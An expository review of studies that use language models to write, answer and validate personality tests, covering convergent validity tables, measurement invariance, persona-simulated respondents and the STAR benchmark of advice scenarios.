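Compliance, a facet of agreeableness, gave the worst results. The table shows how each facet of GPT-4's test (columns) correlated with each facet of the NEO-PI-R (rows). Self-consciousness correlates negatively with the other facets because a high score indicates more anxiety, so only the size of those correlations matters here.

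| NEO-PI-R | Self-consciousness | Gregariousness | Openness to ideas | Compliance | Self-discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | 0.68 | −0.59 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Gregariousness | −0.53 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Openness to ideas | −0.46 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Compliance | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Self-discipline | −0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

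GPT-4's compliance items correlated 0.36 with compliance on the NEO-PI-R, but 0.39 with both gregariousness and openness to ideas. The difference of 0.03 is well within sampling error, but a compliance scale should correlate much more strongly with compliance than with gregariousness or openness to ideas, and this one correlates about equally with all five facets.

Random error explains part of the failure. Both compliance scales are unreliable, which lowers their correlation with each other more than it lowers the scenario scale's correlations with the NEO-PI-R's more reliable scales. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas corrects for this. After correction, the correlation with compliance becomes the highest at 0.63, but only slightly above those with openness to ideas (0.56) and gregariousness (0.55).

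Li and colleagues single out compliance, but openness to ideas and self-discipline also fail Campbell and Fiske's standard, which requires the correlation between matching facets to be the largest in both its row and its column. Only self-consciousness and gregariousness meet it. Openness to ideas on the NEO-PI-R correlates 0.57 with GPT-4's gregariousness items and 0.48 with its openness items. Self-discipline on the NEO-PI-R is more closely related to GPT-4's self-consciousness and gregariousness items than to its self-discipline items.

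Across the table, correlations between different facets average 0.39 in absolute value, not far below the 0.53 for matching ones. People who scored as relaxed in company also tended to score as sociable, curious and disciplined, whichever test they took. These traits may really go together in this sample, or some respondents may have described themselves more favourably than others.

Li and colleagues suggest that the format explains the lower correlation for compliance. Choosing between actions in a scene may draw on a person's knowledge of when compliant behaviour is useful, which rating abstract statements would miss. They may be right, but the same format produced a correlation of 0.68 for self-consciousness, so it would have to affect compliance much more.

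130 college students also completed questionnaires on outcomes, and the results raise further doubts about the compliance items. Compliance on the NEO-PI-R correlated −0.50 with aggression, while GPT-4's compliance items correlated −0.16, which is not clearly different from zero. GPT-4's self-discipline items did better, correlating −0.28 with video game addiction, against −0.47 for the NEO-PI-R. Li and colleagues point out that the NEO-PI-R had an advantage because the outcome questionnaires used the same agree-disagree format. All of the study's outcomes were also self-reported.

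### Expert ratings and tests of other traits

Before they collected these answers, Li and colleagues had seven doctoral students in psychology rate items for content validity. The students judged, among other things, whether each situation was necessary for revealing the trait. If $n$ of $N$ raters say that it is, the content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

With seven raters, an item needs six votes to reach the usual minimum score of 0.71. The 200 unedited items written by ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.71, but a quarter of them got fewer than six votes. On average, the raters agreed with the scoring of 3.78 of an item's four options, so they disagreed with the scoring of about one option in 18.

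These ratings only partly predicted people's answers. Compliance had the lowest average ratio, at 0.60, and also did poorly among respondents. Openness to ideas had the highest ratio, at 0.84, but the lowest retest correlation. This comparison is rough because the rated items were different from the ones people answered, which GPT-4 wrote.

The prompt also made a difference. When it gave examples but did not specify the scoring format, GPT-4 mistakenly produced an item with three low options and one high option. It made the opposite error at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Anyone can catch such errors by counting the high and low options.

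According to Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, write SJTs for the HEXACO model of personality, which adds honesty-humility to five traits that resemble the Big Five. Overall, internal consistency and convergent validity were comparable to those of human-written items, but the items for honesty-humility, emotionality, agreeableness and openness were weaker than those for extraversion and conscientiousness.

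Gregariousness, which Krumm and colleagues studied, thus seems to be one of the easier traits for models to write about. The tests of agreeableness were weak in the study by Zhang and colleagues, as were the tests of compliance, one of its facets, in the study by Li and colleagues. This matters for tests of language models because high agreeableness is one of the most common findings about them.

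People have also taken machine-written tests of ability. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, the original tests had slightly better construct validity than the versions ChatGPT-4 wrote. On several items in one of ChatGPT-4's tests, few people chose the response keyed as correct. Those items may be difficult, or their keys may be wrong.

### Agreement with a questionnaire that the model may know

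Psychologists wrote the NEO-PI-R long before GPT-4 existed, so the two tests in Li and colleagues' study do not share an author, but they may share content. GPT-4's training text probably included descriptions of well-known questionnaires and some of their items, and the model could have turned items it had seen into scenes. The prompts also gave it a definition of each facet.

In a related case, reported in *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Barends and de Vries (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write 24 HEXACO statements, four per trait. They found that none directly overlapped with items in the existing HEXACO inventories. In a sample of 228 people, the statements correlated on average 0.68 with the corresponding scales of a 60-item questionnaire, compared with 0.72 for a short questionnaire written by a human. ChatGPT-4's honesty-humility scale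 was clearly worse than the human-written one, with a correlation of 0.50 compared with 0.65.

Scenes that don't directly overlap with NEO-PI-R statements could still paraphrase them. Li and colleagues could check by having people match each scene to the most similar statement. If many matches were close, the correlation of 0.53 would show that GPT-4 can put familiar content into a new format. The test could still be useful, because people would be answering about the same trait. But it would also inherit any faults in the NEO-PI-R, and the agreement would be weaker evidence that GPT-4 understands the trait well enough to write about situations the questionnaire does not cover.

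Barends and de Vries also asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite its statements to increase either their internal consistency or their content validity. Neither request worked, and the version meant to improve content validity was significantly less consistent on two of the six scales. In all three versions, ChatGPT-4 wrongly labelled an honesty-humility statement as indicating a low level of the trait, and Barends and de Vries overlooked the mistake when they checked the items by hand.

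In Li and colleagues' study, the same person filled in both the scenario test and the questionnaire, so any bias in how people see themselves will affect both, whoever wrote them. Someone who wrongly thinks they are disciplined will choose the disciplined action in a scene and agree with "I am disciplined" in a questionnaire. Ratings by friends or records of behaviour would be a better check, because the respondent does not produce them.

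### Measurement invariance

Suppose that GPT-4's test had passed all these checks with people. Researchers still could not use it to measure GPT-4's self-discipline, or any other model's, without further evidence. They would need measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In a notation close to that of Sühr and colleagues,

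$$P(x \mid w, g) = P(x \mid w)$$

where $x$ is the set of answers, $w$ is the level of the trait and $g$ is the group.

Li and colleagues showed seven raters a Chinese translation of an item by Mussel and colleagues, and all seven judged it unsuitable. In the item, the respondent is at a birthday party among strangers, and a guest mentions that the host would be delighted with a short speech. Two of the options are to explain one's reluctance to the host and to decline outright. Li and colleagues explain that in China, refusing can bring more social pressure than reluctantly agreeing.

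Suppose that, at a given level of self-consciousness, 60% of Germans would decline but only 20% of Chinese people would. If declining earns the point, the Chinese group will score lower on this item even though the two groups are equally self-conscious. The item might still separate shy from confident people within each country.

Researchers test for invariance in steps. They first check that the same items belong together in both groups, then that the loadings are equal, and then that respondents switch from one answer to the next at the same level of the trait. The birthday item could pass the first two checks and fail the last. Lin argues that a test should pass all three checks before anyone compares the average scores of people and models, and that comparisons between different models may need the same evidence.

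Lin also warns against using evidence that a model works well as a research tool to support claims about the model itself. Li and colleagues' study is evidence that GPT-4 can write tests for people. If GPT-4 took its own test and chose the disciplined action in every scene, the answers from the 443 human respondents would not help explain why. The reason might be a stable tendency or training that rewarded sensible advice.

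### Human factor structures in model responses

These two studies used questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, so their results cannot be explained by models answering tests they wrote themselves. Sühr and colleagues compared three models with 1,015,342 people on a Big Five questionnaire of 50 statements. Some statements describe the high end of a trait, and others describe the low end and are reverse-scored. A respondent who answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" therefore gets 4 points for the first and 2 for the second. The agree bias is the difference between the two scores, which is 2 in this example.

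People's agree bias averaged close to zero, while GPT-4's was 0.6 and GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's were about 1.5. GPT-4's bias was larger than 89% of people's, which is unusual but within the human range. The other two models' biases were so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Sühr and colleagues also measured how well the human structure fitted the models' answers in their other experiment, in which models answered the BFI-2 under 100 personas. The table gives the results when each persona answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation.

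| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI, each trait separately | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The figure of 0.71 for people comes from the 50-statement questionnaire, so the last column is not an exact comparison. The simple models did not fit people well either. But when Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into its three facets, as the questionnaire's design intends, the average fit for people rose to 0.90, while GPT-4's fell to 0.55. Llama 2 had the worst fit but the highest alpha, so a study that reported only alpha would have made it look like the best respondent.

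*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people in the UK with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, without using personas. The people and models both answered a 60-statement HEXACO questionnaire and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which covers traits such as sadistic cruelty. The dark scale appeared in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, so these two models could not have learned it.

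The expected six-trait model fitted people's answers only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75, but an exploratory analysis found groups of statements that largely matched the theory. The six-trait model gave impossible results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with correlations above 1, and never reached a solution for GPT-4. In the exploratory analysis of both models' answers, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements. Their answers to the dark scale had too little in common for any factor analysis. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which also made the analysis impossible.

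Total scores would have hidden most of this. People who scored high on honesty-humility tended to score low on a scale called successful psychopathy, with a correlation of −0.57. For GPT-4 the correlation was weaker, at −0.24, but in the expected direction. Peereboom and colleagues note that a researcher who looked only at such correlations might have accepted the questionnaires as valid for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlation ran in the opposite direction, at +0.41.

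### Whether the format is to blame

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not measure the same constructs in models as in people, and that the constructs may not exist in models at all. The results support the first claim much better than the second, because the test's format can also cause a poor fit.

A factor made up of reverse-scored statements suggests that the models were reacting to the direction of the wording. Scenario items have no reversed statements, so an SJT might avoid this problem. The models also received the questionnaires in a prompt written partly as computer code and had to answer with labels such as "H4". Peereboom and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other questionnaires.

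Repeated runs of one model also vary too little for a good factor analysis. In all 401 runs, GPT-4 Turbo gave the lowest possible answer to every statement about sadistic cruelty. These identical answers rule out a factor analysis, but a model with a stable aversion to cruelty would also give them. So would a model trained never to admit to cruelty, and the questionnaire can't distinguish between the two.

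Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more like one individual than a population, but reply that even then the dark traits should have the expected negative correlations with honesty-humility. This reply is weak because the human correlation describes how people differ, and small random changes in one respondent's answers need not follow the same pattern.

The format is probably not the whole explanation. TRAIT used scenarios, but its scores hardly distinguished Machiavellianism from narcissism in models, although the persona prompts may have caused some of that overlap. The models in these studies also date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may answer more coherently.

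An experiment could separate the explanations by measuring the same traits in people and many unrelated models using several formats, including statements, scenarios and open questions. If the human structure appeared in models' answers to scenarios but not to statements, the format would be the likely cause. If models' answers showed no consistent pattern in any format, the traits would describe the models poorly. Li and colleagues have published their 40 items and people's answers to them, so part of such a study could use existing data. In the STAR project, people have also checked and answered scenarios meant for models.

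## Validation by simulated respondents

Recruiting several hundred people to answer a new test costs money and takes weeks, whereas a language model can answer it as several hundred invented people in an afternoon. To validate a test this way, researchers collect a set of persona prompts and have the model answer every item once per persona. This produces a table with a row for each persona and a column for each item. The researchers then compute alpha, factor structure and correlations as if each row were a person.

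The personas supply the variation that repeated runs of one model lack, and the researcher controls how much of it there is. Suppose that the description of persona $j$ implies a trait level $P_j$, and that the model's answer to item $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = P_j + e_{ij}$$

where the error $e_{ij}$ has a variance of 1 and is unrelated across items. If the trait levels have variance $V$, any two items correlate at $r = V/(V+1)$. Mildly different personas, with $V = 0.25$, give a correlation of 0.2, and a ten-item test then has an alpha of 0.71. Extreme personas, with $V = 4$, give a correlation of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.98. The items and the model are the same in both cases. Alpha depends on the sample in human studies too, but psychologists don't write the people in it.

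### Two questionnaires answered by one model

Serapio-García and colleagues published a much-cited validation of this kind in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The team, led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, tested 18 models with methods psychologists use on people. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, larger, instruction-trained models such as GPT-4o emulated human traits most accurately. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls the validation "primarily internal" because it compares a model's scores on one test with its scores on another.

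Psychologists wrote both personality questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, so no model had the advantage of having written them. But when a model answers both as the same persona, it reads the same description of that persona each time. If the description says the persona is talkative, a capable model will choose the talkative answer on either questionnaire. Agreement between the two shows that the model applies a description consistently, and larger models should do this better whether or not they have anything like a trait.

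Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, ran an experiment that helps locate the source of such agreement. They repeated a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. The ratings yielded six factors, which are the basis of the HEXACO model. In the new version, GPT-4 wrote 310 short biographies, with occupations roughly in proportion to the census for England and Wales. It then rated itself on the adjectives as each character.

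The human structure emerged only in part. With six factors, three resembled honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, but the other three had negative alphas. Mercer and colleagues chose ten factors because that solution had the highest average alpha, 0.73. Average alpha may have been a poor guide, since an alpha can be negative simply because nobody reversed the scores of opposite adjectives, such as "messy" and "overneat", before combining them. In the ten-factor solution, nearly all the leading adjectives on the three factors with the highest alphas loaded in the same direction.

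To check convergent validity, Mercer and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire as each of the same 310 characters. They then gave three other models the same questionnaire and biographies. The table shows the correlations between each model's questionnaire scores and GPT-4's adjective ratings, as absolute values because several factors describe the low end of a trait.

| Trait | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Phi-4 | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
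|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Openness | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Average of all six traits | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Replacing GPT-4 with Claude on the second measure hardly reduced the agreement, so answering habits peculiar to GPT-4 can't explain much of it. Both measures still rely on the same biography. If it mentions chronic lateness, any able reader will give the character a low score for conscientiousness. The result shows that different models draw similar conclusions from the biographies GPT-4 wrote. This is useful in a simulation, but it does not show that either measure works for people.

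Phi-4's results are less independent than Claude's because Microsoft distilled Phi-4 from GPT-4. Llama's low correlations are weak evidence against the measures, since a model that small may have failed to follow the biographies.

### Changing the personas

If simulated respondents' traits come from their biographies, different biographies should produce different relations between traits. De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) came across this effect in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*. They had GPT-4 write 2,000 personas and answer three questionnaires as each of them: a ten-item version of the BFI, a scale of sensation seeking and the Short Dark Triad. The results at first looked very human, since the average answers to the BFI items correlated strongly with published averages and the items formed five clear components.

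Mercer and colleagues report that the correlations between constructs changed when the Delft researchers tried a second persona set. A researcher asking whether sensation seeking goes with extraversion could therefore get different answers from the same model and the same questionnaires.

Mercer and colleagues' experiment suggests how this happens. For an earlier set of biographies, they asked GPT-4 to give each character two good qualities and one bad one, and it tended to choose mild flaws such as "bad time management". The characters all gave the same answers on 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "untrustworthy", and no honesty-humility factor appeared. For the later set, they got GPT-4 to include a wider range of flaws. The characters then gave identical answers on only seven adjectives, and dishonesty became one of the clearest factors.

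The two sets also differed in other ways, such as the range of occupations, but Mercer and colleagues consider the change in flaws the most likely cause. The same honesty scale would have looked useless if validated on the earlier characters and might have looked excellent on the later ones.

One remedy is to take the variation from real people. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, note that models often produce less varied data than people do, and base their simulations on interviews designed around personality theory. The researcher then no longer invents how honesty and diligence are related, but the model still generates the interviewee's answer to a new item.

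### Scenarios for simulated police officers

Yost and colleagues used personas with an SJT for police work. Several parties contributed to the study, so it is worth separating their roles.

| Part of the study | Source |
|---|---|
| 20 base scenarios, each with six responses | Experts in personality and organisational psychology |
| Variants of those scenarios | A language model |
| Personas of police officers | GPT-4.1, using demographic data and police memoirs |
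| About 4 million answers | Models from the Gemma and Qwen families, mainly Gemma 3 4B |
| Ratings of 30 scenarios | A psychologist, a patrol officer, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

This division of work avoids the worst problem of having the same model write and take the test. Experts initially linked responses to traits, and the respondents were models from companies other than OpenAI, which developed GPT-4.1. People judged samples of the scenarios and personas, but models gave the answers that were analysed.

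The ratings of the personas show why a second language model is a weak substitute for a human judge. On a five-point scale for realism, the GPT judge's ratings averaged 5, Claude's 4.78 and the human raters' 4.27. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 between the two models overall but only 0.55 between the GPT judge and the human raters. Yost and colleagues warn that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all ratings are high, but the average difference in ratings was also smaller between the models (0.24 points) than between GPT and the humans (0.47 points).

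Yost and colleagues inferred traits from answers using multidimensional item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate several traits at once from a pattern of choices. In one check, they correlated these estimated traits with the answers to the scenarios. Some correlation is guaranteed, because the estimates came from scenario answers.

The response format also makes the trait scores depend on one another. Each scenario offers one response for each HEXACO trait, so a model that picks the honest response can't also pick the conscientious one. If a researcher scored the test by counting choices, the six counts would always add up to the number of scenarios. If the counts also had equal variances, the correlations between them would average $-1/5$, whatever the respondents were like. A more elaborate statistical model can make better use of the choices, but each choice still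 records only which response the tested model preferred to the other five.

The external check is stronger evidence. Yost and colleagues report that trait scores predict results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and EmoBench, which tests emotional intelligence. These benchmarks have their own scoring keys, so the agreement can't come from a mistake in the SJT's key. It could still come from the persona prompt, if a persona described as careless gives careless answers on every test.

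Whether that is a problem depends on what the scores are used for. Yost and colleagues interpret them as stable tendencies in a model's behaviour under a persona, not as human personality. On that interpretation, Gemma's answers are direct observations of the behaviour the researchers want to describe. The same answers would be a simulation if someone used them to predict what real police officers do.

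### Choosing items with virtual respondents

The studies discussed so far do not show how well simulated answers pick out the items that work best for people. Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*. They used questionnaire statements instead of scenarios, and covered the Big Five, Schwartz's ten basic values, and the 24 VIA character strengths. For each theory, four GPT and Llama models wrote four times as many candidate items as an established questionnaire contains. For each Big Five trait, for example, the task was to choose the best ten of 40 items.

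Their main idea concerns mediators, their term for facts about a person that change how a trait shows up in behaviour. An extraverted person might disagree with "I like attending social events" because they already have plenty of friends. An item whose answers depend heavily on such facts measures extraversion poorly.

GPT-4.1 wrote the mediators, and GPT-4.1-mini then simulated 500 respondents. Every prompt described the respondent as highly valuing the trait, then gave a short profile that included one mediator. The simulated respondents answered both the new items and the established questionnaire, and Lim and colleagues ranked each new item by how strongly its answers correlated with the established score. They then had people answer all the same questions, with about 77 participants per survey, and computed the same correlations.

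The table shows the average human correlation for the items that each method chose. In the CAPS version, GPT-4.1 had to write mediators in five categories, such as goals and beliefs, from a theory of personality.

| Method of choosing items | Big Five | Schwartz values | VIA strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.546 | 0.258 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4.1-mini rates each item | 0.599 | 0.332 | 0.561 |
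| Virtual respondents without mediators | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.502 |
| Virtual respondents, free mediators | 0.632 | 0.313 | 0.586 |
| Virtual respondents, CAPS mediators | 0.587 | 0.347 | 0.557 |
| Best items according to people's answers | 0.690 | 0.432 | 0.658 |

With the best kind of mediator for each theory, the chosen items ranked in the top 1% of all possible selections for the Big Five and the top 13% for the other two theories. They closed 51% to 60% of the gap between a random selection and the best one. The true share may be slightly higher, because chance inflates the best selection's score.

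However, Lim and colleagues could tell which kind of mediator worked best only after people had answered, so a researcher without human data wouldn't know which to use. Free mediators were best for the Big Five and the VIA, but for Schwartz's values they did worse than having GPT-4.1-mini rate each item. CAPS mediators were best for Schwartz's values, but recovered only 28% of the gap for the Big Five.

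When the virtual respondents got a real participant's age, country, occupation and similar details instead of a written mediator, the Big Five items they selected averaged 0.516, which is lower than a random choice. A prompt that looks more realistic can therefore produce less useful answers.

The established VIA items had an average correlation of 0.765, well above even the best new items, but the comparison is unfair to the new items. Lim and colleagues' formula correlates each established item with a score that includes the item itself. With four items of equal variance per strength, each would correlate 0.5 with their average even if all four were uncorrelated with each other.

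### Questionnaires from a psychiatric manual and an astrology book

A model can also forecast people's answers without playing individual respondents. Monsa, Zohar and Arzy (2026) tried this in *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*, published in *iScience*. GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and another from an astrology textbook. From the section on paranoid personality disorder, for example, it wrote "often suspects others' motives" and "finds it easy to trust people." Before anyone answered, GPT-4 forecast the average response to each item and the relations between items. Then 600 people answered both questionnaires and the BFI.

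TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* gives the correlations between the forecasts and the human results.

| Forecast | DSM-5 questionnaire | Astrology questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer to each item | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Relations between items | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The astrology book is a control because it describes personality in as much detail as a psychiatric manual but groups traits without any scientific basis. Astrologers assign the twelve signs to four elements and suppose that people born under fire signs share certain characteristics. If GPT-4's way of writing items were enough to make any scale consistent, responses to the fire items should have been as consistent as responses to the DSM-5 items.

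Most of the astrology scales were less consistent, and their items grouped into broad patterns resembling established personality dimensions rather than into the four elements. People's answers therefore contradicted the book's theory, although the statements still described recognisable differences between people. The DSM-5 questionnaire was more consistent, but it also fitted its intended structure less well than the BFI fitted its own.

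The control also shows that forecasting average answers well is weak evidence of validity, since GPT-4 forecast them better for astrology, where the intended constructs failed. An average reflects how common or acceptable a statement is, and adding one point to everybody's answer would change the average without changing any correlation. Monsa and colleagues caution that predicting average responses does not establish that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

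Predicting life outcomes (criterion validity) does not validate the constructs named in a questionnaire's key either. In the Chinese-language news report *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应*, 冯 (2026) writes that both questionnaires predicted outcomes such as depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the BFI did. TechRadar reports that the astrology questionnaire did worse on mental health. Statements about worry or sociability can predict well-being even if someone has sorted them under the wrong headings.

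Still, these forecasts are better evidence than GPT-4's answers to its own test would be, because the 600 participants' answers could prove them wrong. If GPT-4 had wrongly believed that suspicious people find it easy to trust others, its forecast for those two statements would have had the wrong sign, and comparing it with the human data would have revealed the error. The success is evidence that GPT-4 knows something about how people answer, but not evidence about whether GPT-4 is itself suspicious or trusting.

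Some of that knowledge may be quite shallow. *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* compared the correlations between people's answers to 58 items with a numerical measure of how similar the items' wording was, and the two correlated at 0.57. Because wording alone partly predicts how answers correlate, a forecast of 0.74 is less impressive, though the figures come from different questionnaires and aren't strictly comparable.

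People can also forecast correlations between personality items. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus beat most individuals, but the median forecast of a group of academic experts beat both models on most measures, as did a specialised program called PersonalityMap.

### Screening items and replacing people

Forecasts like GPT-4's can save a researcher from testing items that are unlikely to work. Suppose a model forecasts that eight "fire" items will correlate 0.05 with one another on average. The formula for alpha gives 0.30, so the researcher can drop or regroup the items before paying anyone to answer them. If the forecast is wrong, the researcher may lose a few good items, but human responses to the rest can still reveal bad items that the forecast missed.

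Using the forecast instead of human data is much riskier. The correlation between forecasts and results is unaffected by errors that shift every forecast equally. If the model forecast every correlation between items 0.2 too high, it would still rank the item pairs perfectly. But it would forecast an average correlation of 0.25 and an alpha of 0.73, which many researchers would accept, for a scale whose real alpha was 0.30.

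Lim and colleagues found the same difference between ranking and measuring. Their virtual respondents chose good items from each pool, but the best choices correlated only 0.35 with the established scores for Schwartz's values, compared with 0.63 for the Big Five. They needed human participants to discover this. Forecasts may also be less accurate for other populations. Monsa expects weaker results in other languages and cultures because models learn mainly from English text and Western sources.

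Replacing human respondents with simulated ones is most questionable when the same model family wrote the test. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) examined such a case by comparing answers from 111 Italian university students and from GPT to a Big Five questionnaire that GPT had generated in an earlier study. They argue that simulated answers must reproduce the variability of human answers and the relations between traits, not just produce plausible scores. In the subtitle, they answer "Maybe not yet" to the question of whether models can serve as psychometric laboratories.

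## STAR, machine-written scenarios checked and answered by people

STAR is a set of about 2,300 scenarios in which a user asks a chatbot for advice. A Gemini model wrote them, people checked every one, and ten people per scenario said which of two actions they would recommend. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares the advice of 25 language models with those recommendations. Most of the researchers work at Google, which develops Gemini.

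The scenarios cover four traits related to emotional intelligence: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

### From a statement about oneself to advice for someone else

Like TRAIT, STAR began with statements from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. In one empathy item, respondents rate how much they try, when upset with someone, to put themselves in that person's shoes. Gemini 3 Pro rephrased this as a rule for giving advice: a person who is upset with someone should try to put themselves in that person's shoes.

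Gemini 3 then turned the rule into a request from a user. The user's sister has missed the deadline for repaying $500, which the user needs for a date, but she has just lost her job. The user asks whether to request the money now or give her more time. Only giving her more time follows the rule.

The rephrasing makes clear whose perspective the chatbot should take. Without it, if a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, the chatbot could put itself in the place of either the user or the friend. But the rephrasing also changes what the item is about. A considerate person may still advise others to stand up for themselves, so, as with TRAIT, the validation of the original statements doesn't apply to the rephrased ones.

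The numbers changed slightly between the February paper and its later revision.

| Stage | February version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire statements without duplicates | 260 | 260 |
| Statements that could become advice | 161 | 155 |
| Scenarios, 16 for each statement | 2,576 | 2,480 |
| Scenarios that all three raters approved | 2,357 | 2,262 |

One version of the abstract mentions 23,000 scenarios. That figure must refer to the human answers, since 2,262 scenarios with ten answers each make 22,620.

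The statements that dropped out describe abilities, such as being able to tell when people are lying, or reflexes, such as sweating when anxious. Nobody can sensibly recommend these, so STAR covers only the parts of each trait that a person can choose to act on.

### Three raters for every scenario

Three people independently read each scenario with its rule and picked the action that followed the rule. They could also reject the scenario if it presented no real choice or the two actions were not opposites. Taubenfeld and colleagues kept a scenario only if all three approved it and agreed with Gemini's label.

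If Gemini had mislabelled an action, the scenario would have stayed in the test only if all three raters made the same mistake. Three raters guessing at random would all match a given label one time in eight. This check is much more thorough than the one by TRAIT's two raters.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested the raters by shuffling the rules among 100 scenarios, so that each scenario came with another's rule. The raters rejected 87% of these, compared with 8% in the normal procedure. The researchers read the other 13 and found that the new rules happened to fit. The raters were clearly paying attention, and the scenarios they accepted in the normal procedure are coherent and have a defensible key.

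A shuffled rule is an obvious fault, though, and the test doesn't show that the raters would notice subtler ones. In the scenario about the sister, asking for the money is both less empathetic and more assertive than giving her time, so a model that recommends giving her time might be high in empathy or low in assertiveness. TRAIT's item about the project deadline had the same problem, and raters who only match actions to rules have no reason to reject such items.

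### Gemini as author, respondent and judge

The 25 models tested include Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and three of Google's smaller Gemma models. The paper credits the scenarios to "Gemini 3" without specifying the version, so the model that wrote them is either one of the tested models or closely related to them. Taubenfeld and colleagues do not examine this overlap, although they did account for related models when measuring how often models agree with one another, by using only one model from each series.

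Gemini models may have an advantage on this test because of how Gemini wrote the scenarios. For each scenario, the prompt specified whether people should prefer the action that follows the rule, prefer the opposite action, or find the choice ambiguous. Gemini had to write circumstances that would lead people to that judgment. A Gemini model that later takes the test may interpret the circumstances as they were meant to be read, and so recommend the action they were written to favor.

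Human answers limit this advantage because they replace Gemini's targets in the analysis. If Gemini wrote a scenario to make people favour waiting, but nine of the ten favoured acting at once, a Gemini model that recommends waiting counts as disagreeing with people. The author can therefore lose points in STAR for its own mistaken idea, which was impossible on the invented test with 20 wrong keys.

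The targets could also help detect a self-authorship effect. A researcher could take the scenarios in which people's answers contradicted the target and check whether Gemini models' answers matched the target more often than other models' answers did. A fully crossed design would be a stronger test.

The tested models answered in their own words, in at most two sentences. Gemini also served as the judge, with Gemini 3 Flash classifying each answer by which of the two actions it recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 classifications and found all of them correct, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. But 100 answers from 25 models are only about four per model, too few to show whether the judge treats Gemini's answers differently.

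Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that this kind of classification leaves little room for favouritism, and they are probably right. The judge decides only whether an answer tells the user to wait or to ask for the money, not which answer is better, and two sentences are usually enough to make the advice clear. The researchers left out the 4% of answers that the judge couldn't classify. But the action that opposes the rule always comes first in the printed prompt, so a judge that leaned towards the first option in doubtful cases would shift every model's score in the same direction.

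### The trait-positive rate

The trait-positive rate of a scenario is the share of answers that choose the action expressing the trait. For people, it comes from the ten participants. For a model, it comes from 20 answers to the same prompt, sampled with some randomness. The distributional gap between them is

$$\text{gap}(s) = \left|\,\text{TPR}_{\text{people}}(s) - \text{TPR}_{\text{model}}(s)\,\right|$$

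Participants could also call the two actions about equally good, which counts as half a vote for each. Suppose four people would give the sister more time, five would ask for the money and one is neutral. The human rate for giving her more time is then 4.5 out of 10, or 45%. If 18 of a model's 20 answers recommend giving her more time, its rate is 90% and the gap is 45 points.

The gap does not depend on the trait label. If Gemini had wrongly labelled asking for the money as the empathetic action, the two rates would become 55% and 10%, and the gap would still be 45 points. Directional alignment, the study's other main measure, records whether the model and the majority of people prefer the same action, so reversing the labels would not change it either. Both measures show how well a model's advice matches people's advice, and interpreting them requires no theory of empathy. Only the average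 scores for each trait depend on the labels.

### Where people agreed

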